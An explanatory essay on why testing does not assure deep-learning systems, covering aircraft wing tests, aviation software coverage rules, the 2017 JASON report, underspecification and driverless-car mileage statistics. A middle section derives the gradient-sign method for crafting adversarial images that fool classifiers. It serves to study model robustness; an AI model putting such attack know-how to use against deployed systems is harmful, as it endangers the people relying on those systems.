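# Why testing to failure does not assure deep-learning systems, and the demand for systems that explain what they have learned

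## What testing to failure proves, and what is different about learned software

Testing to failure means loading a structure or machine until it breaks, to learn its limits and set a safety margin. It is one source of assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. Deep learning, the technique behind most current artificial intelligence, produces software that differs from both machines and conventional programs. A training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the program gives good answers on examples, so nobody writes the rules it follows. Armed forces, aircraft makers and car makers want to use this software where a mistake can kill, so they need to know what evidence would justify confidence in it. The US Department of Defense, among others, has funded research into systems that can report what they have learned.

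No finite set of tests covers every situation. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) describes assurance as the exploration of potentially infinite possibilities with finite resources, which can produce credible reasons for confidence but no absolute guarantee. Much therefore depends on the link between the cases engineers tested and the far more numerous cases they did not. Physics provides most of that link for a wing, and disciplined programming provides most of it for conventional software.

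### A wing loaded until it breaks

An airliner's limit load is the greatest load that engineers expect it to meet in service. Under US rules, its ultimate load is the limit load multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5. *Strength and deformation* (2010), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the structure to carry the ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing.

In January 1995 Boeing took its new 777 past that point. It tested the second 777 off the assembly line, according to Boeing's *777 Full Scale Static Testing, January 1995*. Aviation Week reported that the test lasted two and a half hours and bent each wing about 25 feet before the wings snapped, as forecast, under a load of 500,000 pounds. Boeing's *Ultimate Load Test of 777 Wing, 1995* gives the breaking point as 154 per cent of limit load.

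When engineers test a wing to failure, their prediction of the failure matters as much as the failure itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains in *Proof of Structure* (2014) that testing alone is impractical in most cases, so most of the evidence for a new airframe comes from calculation. It considers calculations for complex structures reliable only when full-scale tests have validated them. Breaking the wing therefore checks the calculation, which engineers then use for loads they did not test.

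This works because regulation keeps the wings on the production line nearly identical to the wing in the rig. Where the failure of a single part would destroy a component, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Material strength properties and material design values* requires manufacturers to assume only as much strength as the material will show with 99 per cent probability, at 95 per cent confidence. If a manufacturer relies on testing alone for such a part, the FAA suggests raising the test loads on metal by 15 per cent, in case the specimen was stronger than most.

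Testing to failure also works because a structure responds smoothly to load. A little more force produces a little more bending, and a wing that holds at 150 per cent will hold at 120 per cent in the same direction. FlightGlobal reported that when Boeing tested a wing box for its later 787, it raised the load in steps of 10 per cent up to 130 per cent, then steadily until the structure failed. The loads between those steps didn't need separate tests. But metal and composites weaken under repeated loads that they could bear once, so manufacturers run a separate fatigue test. Boeing's *Bending the 777-9* (2026) reports that its test rig had put one airframe through more than 63,000 cycles by July 2026.

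When a structure fails early, engineers can usually find the cause and make a local repair. In May 2009 the wings of a 787 test airframe began to come apart where they join the body, just above limit load. Boeing's computer models had not predicted this. According to Aerospace Testing International, the company blamed manufacturing problems and insiders blamed the design, but either way the fault was in how the join passed load through its titanium fasteners. Engineers modified the join at 34 points and retested the same airframe, which passed at 150 per cent of limit load in March 2010. The Columbian's *Boeing 777X's fuselage tears open in test* reports that the 777X reached 148 per cent on its first attempt before the skin under the fuselage buckled just behind the wing. According to the article, regulators were expected to accept a local reinforcement, supported by analysis, without a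 second test. This is consistent with the FAA's guidance that the need for more testing depends on how well the manufacturer understands the failure.

### Requirements, traceability and coverage

Copies of a program are identical, so testers need not worry about variation between them, but a program's behavior does not always change smoothly with its input. A program consists largely of decisions, and a tiny change in an input can send it down a path that no test has reached. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) observes that the statistical methods that work for physical devices do not carry over to software, and that it is dangerous to draw conclusions about software quality unless every possible input has been tested.

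Aviation regulators address this by demanding evidence about how developers built the program as well as how it ran. The main guideline is DO-178C, which the FAA accepts in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) as one means of compliance. DO-178C sorts software into levels by the worst effect a malfunction could have, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). By Rushby's count, it sets 71 objectives for the most critical software.

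Developers start from written requirements, refine them into more detailed ones, and turn those into code, recording at each step which item came from which. This record, called traceability, runs in both directions. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) states the principle that every line of code is there for a reason and every requirement has code that meets it. Traceability also helps engineers find the cause of a failure. NASA's software handbook notes that test engineers can follow the links up from a failed test to see whether the requirement itself was unclear or incomplete. When a developer changes approved software, the FAA asks for an analysis of what the change affects and which checks the developer must repeat.

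Verification checks whether a product meets its requirements, and validation checks whether it does what its users need. A program can pass verification and fail validation. Rushby wrote in 2015 that investigators had traced some serious airliner incidents to faulty requirements that the software carried out correctly, but none to faulty software.

Tests based on requirements may never run code that no requirement calls for. Structural coverage closes this gap by measuring how much of the code the tests exercised. Suppose a program must sound a warning if the landing gear is up (A) or the flaps are in the wrong position (B). Statement coverage, the weakest measure, requires only that every statement run at least once. Decision coverage requires that the decision come out both true and false. Two tests achieve that, one with only A true and one with both false, but they would pass even if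 the programmer had forgotten B. Level A software must meet a stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Here that takes a third test, with only B true.

The stricter measure, used in aviation, is a compromise, because testing every combination of inputs can take too long. A decision with n inputs has 2ⁿ combinations, but the aviation measure can require as few as n + 1 tests. Hayhurst and colleagues found real airborne code with 36 or more conditions in a single decision. Running every combination of 36 inputs at a hundred tests a second would take about 22 years, whereas the aviation measure requires at least 37 tests.

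### A network small enough to work by hand

A neural network can learn the same warning rule without anyone writing it down. It consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds another number called a bias, and usually applies a simple function to the sum. In the most common version, which Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) set out in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, that function replaces negative results with zero. Deep learning uses networks with many layers. The smallest useful example has two inputs, two hidden units and one output, and the whole program is three lines long:

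```
h1 = max(0, w1*A + w2*B + b1)
h2 = max(0, w3*A + w4*B + b2)
output = v1*h1 + v2*h2 + c
```

A and B are 1 for true and 0 for false, and an output near 1 means "sound the warning". All four w's are set to 1, b1 to 0, b2 to −1, v1 to 1, v2 to −1 and c to 0. The values of h1 and h2 are the network's activations. The table gives them for all four inputs, with the output for two values of v2.

| A | B | h1 | h2 | Output if v2 = −1 | Output if v2 = −2 |
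|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With v2 at −1, the network computes "A or B". With v2 at −2, it computes "A or B, but not both", so the warning stays silent when both faults occur together. The three lines of code are the same in both cases. In a conventional program, a reader could find the word "or" and the requirement behind it, but here the rule exists only in the joint effect of nine numbers.

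Training finds those numbers. Suppose the network starts with v2 at −2 and the developer supplies the example A = 1, B = 1, with 1 as the correct output. The network outputs 0. The training algorithm calculates how a small change in each of the nine numbers would affect the error, then moves each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. At a typical small step size, v2 goes from −2 to −1.99, v1 from 1 to 1.02, w3 and w4 from 1 to 0.98, and the rest by similar amounts. The output for that example rises from 0 to 0.21. The step also changes outputs that were already correct, moving the one for A = 1, B = 0 from 1 to 1.05. Many such steps, over all four examples, produce a network that computes "A or B". The developer chose the layout, the examples and the step size, but never stated the rule.

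This changes what the aviation evidence can show. A single test with A = 1 and B = 0 runs every line of the program and gives the right answer, whichever of the two rules the network has learned. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel argue in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) that developers of full-sized networks can also meet the structural coverage objectives, but that coverage reveals little because the behaviour is in the weights and the code has hardly any branches. They also judge it practically impossible to trace individual weights to particular functions. A patient reader can do this for a network with nine weights, but by 2019 networks could have hundreds of millions, as Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues noted in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (2019).

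Certification engineers have found a way to handle neural networks in less critical uses. Dmitriev and colleagues showed that a network can satisfy every objective for Level D, largely because that level sets no objectives for detailed requirements, which the trained network replaces. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes an attempt at Level C with a network that recognises airport signs. Of the 23 objectives in its analysis, the project met 14 directly and covered four by testing the network model instead of the final executable code. For the other five, it relied on the design of the surrounding system for assurance.

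### Language models, interpretability and explanation

A language model is a large neural network trained on text. Given a passage, it outputs a probability for each word or fragment that might come next. In an example from San Diego State University course slides, the probabilities are 0.894 for "night", 0.045 for "evening" and 0.039 for "day". The program can write a whole answer by repeatedly picking a word, adding it to the passage and running the network again. Good predictions require implicit knowledge. In another example from the slides, a chicken did not cross the road "because it was too tired". Here "it" means the chicken, but if "tired" is changed to "wide", "it" means the road. A model can learn to handle both sentences although no developer wrote a rule about pronouns, chickens or roads. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, and with tools such as a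 web browser it can also carry out tasks.

Developers usually check a trained network by testing it on examples held back from training. Kohli and colleagues point out that this measures average performance but not the worst case. They define a bug as behaviour that departs from the specification, and add that correct behaviour is often hard to specify precisely. This is especially hard for a language model, which may receive almost any request. Formal verification gives a stronger guarantee than testing on examples, because it proves mathematically that a system satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated range, but someone must still specify the property.

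Interpretability is the study of what a model has learned and how it computes its outputs, often by examining its activations and weights. An explanation is an account of a model's output or behaviour given to a person, and it is called a self-report when the system itself provides it. Huang and colleagues treat explanation and certification as equally important grounds for trust. They draw on the practice of established industries, where manufacturers demonstrate that a product behaves correctly before it enters service and investigators explain any unexpected behaviour afterwards.

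An explanation is faithful if it matches what caused the output. Suppose the small network has learned "A or B", both faults are present, and someone explains the warning by saying that the landing gear was up. The gear was up, so this explanation is plausible, but it is not faithful. If A were set to 0, the output would still be 1, because the flaps alone are enough to trigger the warning. A pilot who trusted the explanation would lower the gear and wrongly expect the warning to stop.

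## The 2017 JASON report: why deep learning is hard to verify

In 2016 the Pentagon's research and engineering office asked JASON, a group of scientists that advises it, to review the state of artificial intelligence. Much of the resulting report, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), is favourable. JASON expected AI to become integral to most future defence systems, and reported that neural networks beat typical human performance at tasks such as face recognition.

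In the fourth chapter, JASON warns that deep learning is weak on the "ilities", its term for reliability, maintainability, verifiability, "attackability" and other qualities that engineers expect of a finished product. JASON also doubts that the usual verification and validation methods would work on deep learning. The Federation of American Scientists, which publicised the report that January, called the difficulty of validation a major obstacle to military use.

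### The argument of chapter 4

The chapter starts from a 1990 paper in which the computer scientist Mary Shaw asked whether software engineering was really engineering. She described three stages in the growth of a discipline. At first, talented individuals practise a craft. Then a commercial market develops, and producers follow procedures found by trial and error. In the last stage, professional engineering, trained practitioners use science to analyse designs quantitatively. Writing compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, had gone from an art to a rigorous discipline in this way. JASON placed deep learning early in the commercial stage and suspected that something in the nature of neural networks might keep it there.

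Developers can write a network's code to professional standards, but the millions or billions of numbers it learns are harder to verify. These numbers depend on the training data, the order in which the training algorithm processes the data, and the algorithm itself. Networks trained differently for the same job will therefore have different numbers and, in JASON's words, "in the tails will likely give different results", meaning on rare inputs far from the typical ones. Since nobody can tell from a network's numbers how it will behave, JASON concludes that its response to all possible inputs is "unknowable".

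The chapter supports this conclusion with geometry. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three values per pixel, so it can be treated as a single point in a space of 3 million dimensions. Most points in that space look like pure noise. Pictures of animals lie on thin, intricate surfaces within it, and a network has to learn which parts belong to which animal. JASON considered the common picture of tidy regions with a border between them badly misleading. Its example was a photograph that a network labelled "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence. After researchers added a faint pattern resembling noise, the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence, though a person would see the same panda. JASON inferred that such a large space will always contain pockets that the network misclassifies, which some commercial products can tolerate but military systems probably cannot.

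JASON advised using networks as components of hybrid systems, in which other parts supervise the network and engineers can verify the whole system. The chapter contains no new experiments, but researchers have since tested most of the steps in its argument.

### How tiny changes add up

The panda comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network gets it wrong. Making one closely resembles training, except that the attacker leaves the weights alone, calculates how a small change in each pixel value would affect the error, and adjusts the pixels to increase it.

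Let x be the list of n pixel values and J(x) the network's error on the correct label. Let gᵢ be the rate at which the error rises as pixel value i rises; the list of these rates is the gradient, g. For a small change η,

```
J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g1*η1 + g2*η2 + ... + gn*ηn
```

Suppose the attacker may change each value by at most ε. Each product in the sum is largest when ηᵢ equals +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. The most damaging change is therefore

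```
η = ε * sign(g)
```

and it raises the error by about ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). If the rates have an average size of m, that is ε × m × n. The limit on each pixel stays the same however large the image is, but the total effect grows with the number of pixels.

Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and converts this score into a probability that the picture shows a gibbon, using the usual logistic function. Changing one pixel value by an ε of 0.007 moves the score by only 0.00007. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 values. If every change raises the score, the total rise is about 10.5. A rise from −5 to 5.5 takes the probability from 0.7 per cent to 99.6 per cent. For an input with 3 million dimensions, the score would rise by 210.

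Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect, because the pushes mostly cancel. They typically add up to 0.00007 × √150,528, or about 0.03. An engineer could add random noise to this image a billion times and not expect the label to change, even though an equally small change exists that would change it. Random testing can therefore miss a weakness that a deliberate search finds in one step.

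For the panda, Goodfellow and colleagues set ε to 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest change that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The formula only pushes the image away from the correct label, and the model happened to label the result "gibbon", although JASON described the added pattern as the most direct route from panda to gibbon. The method also worked on very simple models. One that told handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6 per cent of ordinary digits and 99 per cent of altered ones, which people could still read.

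The derivation assumes that the network's output changes linearly near the image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the output is less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The attack works, but linearity is at best an incomplete explanation of why.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the geometry that JASON could only describe in outline. They repeatedly adjusted random noise until a network was more than 90 per cent confident that it showed, for example, a cat, then estimated how many dimensions the resulting images spanned. Each image had 3,072 values, and the images generated for a class spanned about 3,060 dimensions. Real photographs of the class spanned about 10 by the same measure. The network's "cat" region thus spans nearly all the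 dimensions of the space, and any picture of a dog or an aeroplane lies close to it. If this is right, the chapter's talk of "pockets" understated the problem. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions resisted attack better, a correlation that is consistent with this explanation but can't establish it.

### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

The obvious fix is to include adversarial examples in the training data. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a network that read digits, its error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Its average confidence in the remaining errors was 81.4 per cent, so a user could not have relied on low confidence to spot them.

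Researchers have since improved on this method and now compare results on a public leaderboard called RobustBench. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench scores each model against a standard set of four attacks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) examines four strong models trained in this way on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The best of them labelled 79.7 per cent of a sample of ordinary images correctly, and 62.3 per cent when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4 parts in 255. The attacks therefore overturned about 22 per cent of its correct answers, and an undiscovered attack might overturn more.

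This is real progress, given that a change of about one part in 255 was enough to make a network label the panda a gibbon. But the training protects only against small changes to individual pixels, and does not guarantee correct answers in fog or through a different camera. Salvatore and colleagues judge that after a decade of work, networks are still far less robust than human vision.

### Equal scores, different networks

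The claim that differently trained networks diverge "in the tails" has held up well. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image network, ResNet-50, varying only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. They tested the copies on ordinary images, artificially degraded images, and ObjectNet, a collection of images showing familiar objects in varied settings and positions. They also tested 30 copies of BiT, a larger network trained on far more data. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

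| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

On ordinary images, the copies of ResNet-50 scored almost the same. On pixelated images their scores varied more than 20 times as much, and a copy's score on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its score on degraded ones. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. The training task does not determine which of many equally accurate networks the procedure returns, and those networks can behave very differently in use. The familiar problem of misleading training data is different, because it would tend to give every copy the same fault. BiT was much more accurate on every test,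 but its copies still varied far more on some degraded images than on ordinary ones.

The divergence also occurs on ordinary images. Two copies of ResNet-50 with nearly the same accuracy gave different answers on 16 per cent of the ordinary test images. In the categories that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, they disagreed on about 25 per cent of the ordinary images and 51 per cent of those from ObjectNet.

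The researchers found the same pattern in medical networks intended for real use. Ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on pictures from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test. The evidence was weaker for a network that classifies skin conditions. Its versions varied in accuracy between skin types, but chance could explain much of this for all but one type, and the researchers called the result exploratory.

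Testing to failure is useful partly because the tested specimen closely matches the product in service, and underspecification undermines that match. Copies of a finished network are identical, but a retrained network is a new specimen even if its developer follows exactly the same training procedure. JASON noted that most AI models need at least periodic retraining, so engineers would have to repeat their stress tests each time. To address underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues propose testing explicitly for each behaviour that the application requires. This helps only with requirements that someone has thought of, and JASON cited commercial experience that it is very hard to foresee all the serious errors.

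### Counting neurons instead of lines of code

Structural coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, because nearly any input runs all of the code. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that one randomly chosen input achieved 100 per cent code coverage in most of the systems it examined. The paper proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, the share of a network's units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test. By that measure, the same input covered less than 10 per cent.

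The testing tool DeepXplore takes several networks trained for the same task and alters an input until they disagree, while trying to activate units that earlier tests left inactive. A disagreement means that at least one network is wrong, so nobody has to work out the correct answer for every test. The tool found thousands of errors in 15 networks. For example, a driving network correctly steered left for one picture, but turned right into a guard rail when the picture was made slightly darker.

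Finding errors this way does not show that neuron coverage is a good measure of testing. The landing-gear warning network in the previous section shows why it might not be. Both of its hidden units are active when both faults are present, so that single test gives 100 per cent neuron coverage. If v1 and v2 are changed to 0 and c to 1, the network passes the same test with the same coverage, but it sounds the warning whether or not anything is wrong. A branch in a program usually has a purpose that a test can check, whereas a unit in a network contributes to many answers, by amounts that depend on the other units.

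Experiments have mostly supported this doubt. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that earlier successes probably came from deliberately searching for adversarial inputs and owed little to high coverage. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reached the conclusion in its title. For *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues generated 2,095 sets of tests for eight networks, using a method designed to raise coverage. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and finding defects, and 33 showed a negative correlation. Raising coverage also tended to make the test images less realistic.

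An adaptation of modified condition/decision coverage, the strict measure that aviation uses, did no better. In a small experiment with 200 test sets, *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) found that sets with higher coverage tended to contain a smaller share of adversarial inputs (correlation −0.54).

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) extended the question to language models, including BERT and GPT-2, which are small by current standards. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32 per cent more coverage than inputs with harmless noise. Coverage usually rose with the variety of the test set, so engineers can use it to detect when their tests are too alike. Some researchers now measure coverage of the space of inputs instead of the network's units. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) describes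 one such measure as strongly correlated with finding faults. This measure is closer to what testers need, but it depends on a good description of the inputs the system will receive.

### Ordinary software and human judgement

One objection to JASON's argument is that nobody can test ordinary software exhaustively either. Pei and colleagues give the example of a program that fails only when its input is the hexadecimal number deadbeef. If the input can be any 32-bit number, a random test has about one chance in 4.3 billion of exposing the fault. A conventional program that reads a 1,000 by 1,000 colour image has as many possible inputs as a network that reads one, a number with more than 7 million digits. Harel-Canada and colleagues point out that even code coverage is a doubtful guide to how many defects a set of tests will find. The objection is correct about testing, because neither the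 number of possible inputs nor the existence of untested ones sets neural networks apart.

Conventional programs and neural networks differ in the evidence that engineers can add to the tests. The instruction that checks for deadbeef is in the program's code, so a reviewer can ask which requirement it serves, a coverage tool will report that no test has triggered it, and a programmer can remove it without disturbing the rest. A developer who finds an adversarial example has no such instruction to remove and usually retrains the network, which changes many weights at once and may alter its behaviour elsewhere.

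This advantage is greatest for software built to aviation standards, and much smaller for a sprawling program that its maintainers no longer understand. Also, not every network is "unknowable". Researchers have proved that some small networks, such as one for avoiding aircraft collisions, have certain properties for every input in a stated range. The chapter's argument is stronger for large networks that take images or text than for neural networks in general.

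Another objection is that people are opaque too. No examiner can trace a pilot's decisions to particular brain cells, yet pilots earn their licences by passing a limited number of tests, so opacity alone cannot be a reason to reject a system. Examiners, though, know from long experience how people see things and what mistakes they make. Someone who recognises a runway in twenty photographs will almost certainly recognise it in the next one, but it is less clear that a network will.

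Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures, each tuned so that two attack-resistant networks confidently put it in different categories, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two categories, with ten people judging each picture. The majority view of the other participants predicted an individual's choice 85 to 87 per cent of the time, while the four networks predicted it 49 to 51 per cent, no better than chance.

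The design accounts for part of that result. When two networks give opposite answers and a person must choose between them, exactly one network agrees with the person, so average agreement has to be about 50 per cent. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the pictures, most of them near the top of the RobustBench leaderboard in February 2025. They agreed with participants 67.3 per cent of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time. The pictures were artificial and came from only eight categories, so the gap may be smaller in everyday use. Still, it suggests that human judgement is a poor guide to how a network will classify an unfamiliar image, even a network hardened against attack. People also earn trust through long records of safe performance, but a machine can need an enormous amount of driving or flying to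 build a comparable record.

### Supervising a network with other software

The advice to build hybrid systems has held up in certification work, where the runway sign project relied on the surrounding system in this way. Supervision works best when the supervisor can check the network's output without having to perform the same task. A conventional program can reject a steering command that would overturn a vehicle, whatever data the network has been given, but it cannot confirm that a picture shows a panda unless it can recognise pandas itself.

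A second network could do that, but the two may share weaknesses. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave their original network adversarial digits designed to fool their hardened one, it misread 40.9 per cent of them. The hardened network misread 19.6 per cent of the digits designed to fool the original. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that DeepXplore cannot detect an error that all of the networks it compares make. They expected such errors to be rare because developers usually train their networks independently, but the adversarial digits show that an attacker can cause them deliberately.

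## Driverless cars: how much testing would be enough

A developer who cannot predict a network's behaviour from its weights can still test it in a car and count the failures. Engineers call this black-box testing because they look only at whether the system fails, not at how it works. They can use statistics to calculate how many miles of driving they need. Testing for common, less serious crashes is feasible, but testing for deaths would take more miles than any company could drive before carrying passengers.

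### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose each trial, such as a mile of driving, has the same chance p of failure, and no trial affects another. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If n is large enough to bring that chance down to 5 per cent, a system with a failure chance of p or more would have at least a 95 per cent chance of failing during the test. Completing n trials without a failure therefore supports, with 95 per cent confidence, the claim that the failure chance is below p.

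```
(1 - p)^n ≤ 0.05
n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 - p)
n ≈ 3 / p
```

The last line follows because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. For a failure chance of 1 in 100, the exact answer is 299 trials and the rule gives 300.

The rule requires very long tests when failures must be very rare. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports that civil aviation commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To support the claim that a system meets this requirement, testers would need to run it for about 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. The requirement is reasonable because, in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just meets it still has about a 10 per cent chance of failing catastrophically at least once, and each aircraft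 has many such systems.

Running many copies at once helps, but not enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a requirement ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that even with 10,000 copies tested in parallel, the expected time to the first failure would be 114 years.

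Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by asking what an observer should believe about a system that has run without failing. If the observer knew nothing about the system beforehand, t hours without a failure give even odds that it will run for another t hours without one. So a thousand hours without a failure are good evidence about the next thousand hours, but very weak evidence about the next million.

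Testers can't shorten the testing of a driving system by overloading it, as they would with a wing. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this method needs an identifiable stress to increase and a smooth response to it, and that software usually has neither. A tester can make a drive longer or busier, but there is no setting equivalent to 150 per cent of limit load.

### The mileage for a driverless car

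In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, Kalra and Paddock applied this kind of arithmetic to cars. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it was no more deadly than human drivers, a driverless fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death, a figure obtained by dividing 3 by the human death rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If there were one death, the same method would require about 435 million miles.

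A test with no failures only sets an upper limit on the failure rate. Estimating the rate takes much longer, because testers have to count failures. The random error in a count of x events is roughly √x, so with 95 per cent confidence the relative error is 1.96/√x. Reducing that to 20 per cent requires observing 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate. The table gives the miles needed for each kind of claim, with human rates per 100 million miles in the headings.

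| Claim to support | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The failure rate, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20 per cent better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row also requires an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Without that condition, 5 billion miles would be enough for deaths, but a fleet that was 20 per cent safer would have only an even chance of passing. Smaller improvements are harder to prove, and a 5 per cent reduction in deaths would require 215 billion miles.

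Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release. At the time, Google's 55 test cars, the forerunners of Waymo's fleet, had driven about 1.3 million miles. According to a California State Assembly paper, all the companies with permits in the state together logged only a little over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. At that pace, they would need about 30 years to reach 275 million.

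### What has to stay the same

The calculation holds only if the system and its environment do not change and the trials are a fair sample of the conditions the system will meet. It also requires that nobody is choosing inputs to make the system fail.

Retraining breaks the assumption that the system is fixed. A retrained network is in effect a new system, and the old one's failure-free miles do not automatically count for it. A fleet that covers 4 million miles a week would need about 16 months to drive 275 million. If its developer updates the software more often than that, no version will complete the distance.

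Repairs cause the same difficulty even when they are meant to make the system safer. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the harm a bad fix can do has no upper limit, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time afterwards.

A long series of repairs does not by itself show that a system is safe, because testing finds the frequent faults first and leaves the rare ones. Butler and Finelli examined data from an experiment in which programmers found and removed bugs one at a time. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the aviation requirement, but testers would have to wait about 340,000 years for the 23rd bug to appear. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of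 the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Distribution shift violates the other assumptions, even if the software stays the same. A car that has driven safely in one city for a year faces new conditions when it enters another city, or when roadworks begin in its own. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that engineers had no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Snow is an obvious gap in Waymo's evidence, since the cities in its published comparison get very little.

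RAND's calculation ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. A researcher objected to this in December 2025 in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. The researcher argued that nobody would put a car on the road without extensive precautions, so it makes more sense to ask how much the miles add to developers' existing confidence. This is a fairer description of how engineers reason, and later work by the same group extends it to cars whose software or use has changed. But it mostly shifts the burden of proof to justifying the confidence developers had before the test. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, testers who want even odds that a system will run for a million hours, but can test it for only a thousand, essentially have to believe the claim before they start. The researcher agreed that strong claims remain hard to prove.

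### What simulation can replace

A simulator can run huge numbers of trials without risk to anyone and repeat them whenever the software changes. It can also stage events that a test driver might wait years to see. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its own software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

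In 1993, computing speed was a serious obstacle. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a day could be shown to meet the strict aviation requirement after 1.3 years of accelerated tests, if each test took a tenth of a second. For a system receiving ten inputs a second, as is typical of flight control, the tests would take more than a million years. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that faster and cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They argued that confidence then depends on whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that marks each result as a pass or a failure is correct.

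It is hard to establish that a simulator reproduces what a car's cameras and lasers would detect, including a half-fallen cone or a worker's hand signal. To estimate a failure rate, the simulator must also present situations about as often as real roads do, or its users must know how to correct for the difference, which is also hard to establish. Developers can only simulate what they have thought of or recorded. The Chandler study drew on crashes that people had caused, so it was a good test of whether the software avoids human mistakes, but it was much less likely to expose mistakes that human drivers seldom make.

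### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo's cars have now driven enough miles to answer some of RAND's questions. The company's own analysis covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had more than 1,000 over the same distance, and the difference is too large to be due to chance.

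The comparison depends on the figure for human drivers, which Waymo calculated from police records. Waymo adjusted this figure for where its cars drive and raised it on the assumption that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. Crashes in which an airbag went off, for which Waymo made no such correction, were also 82 per cent less frequent. The company publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis.

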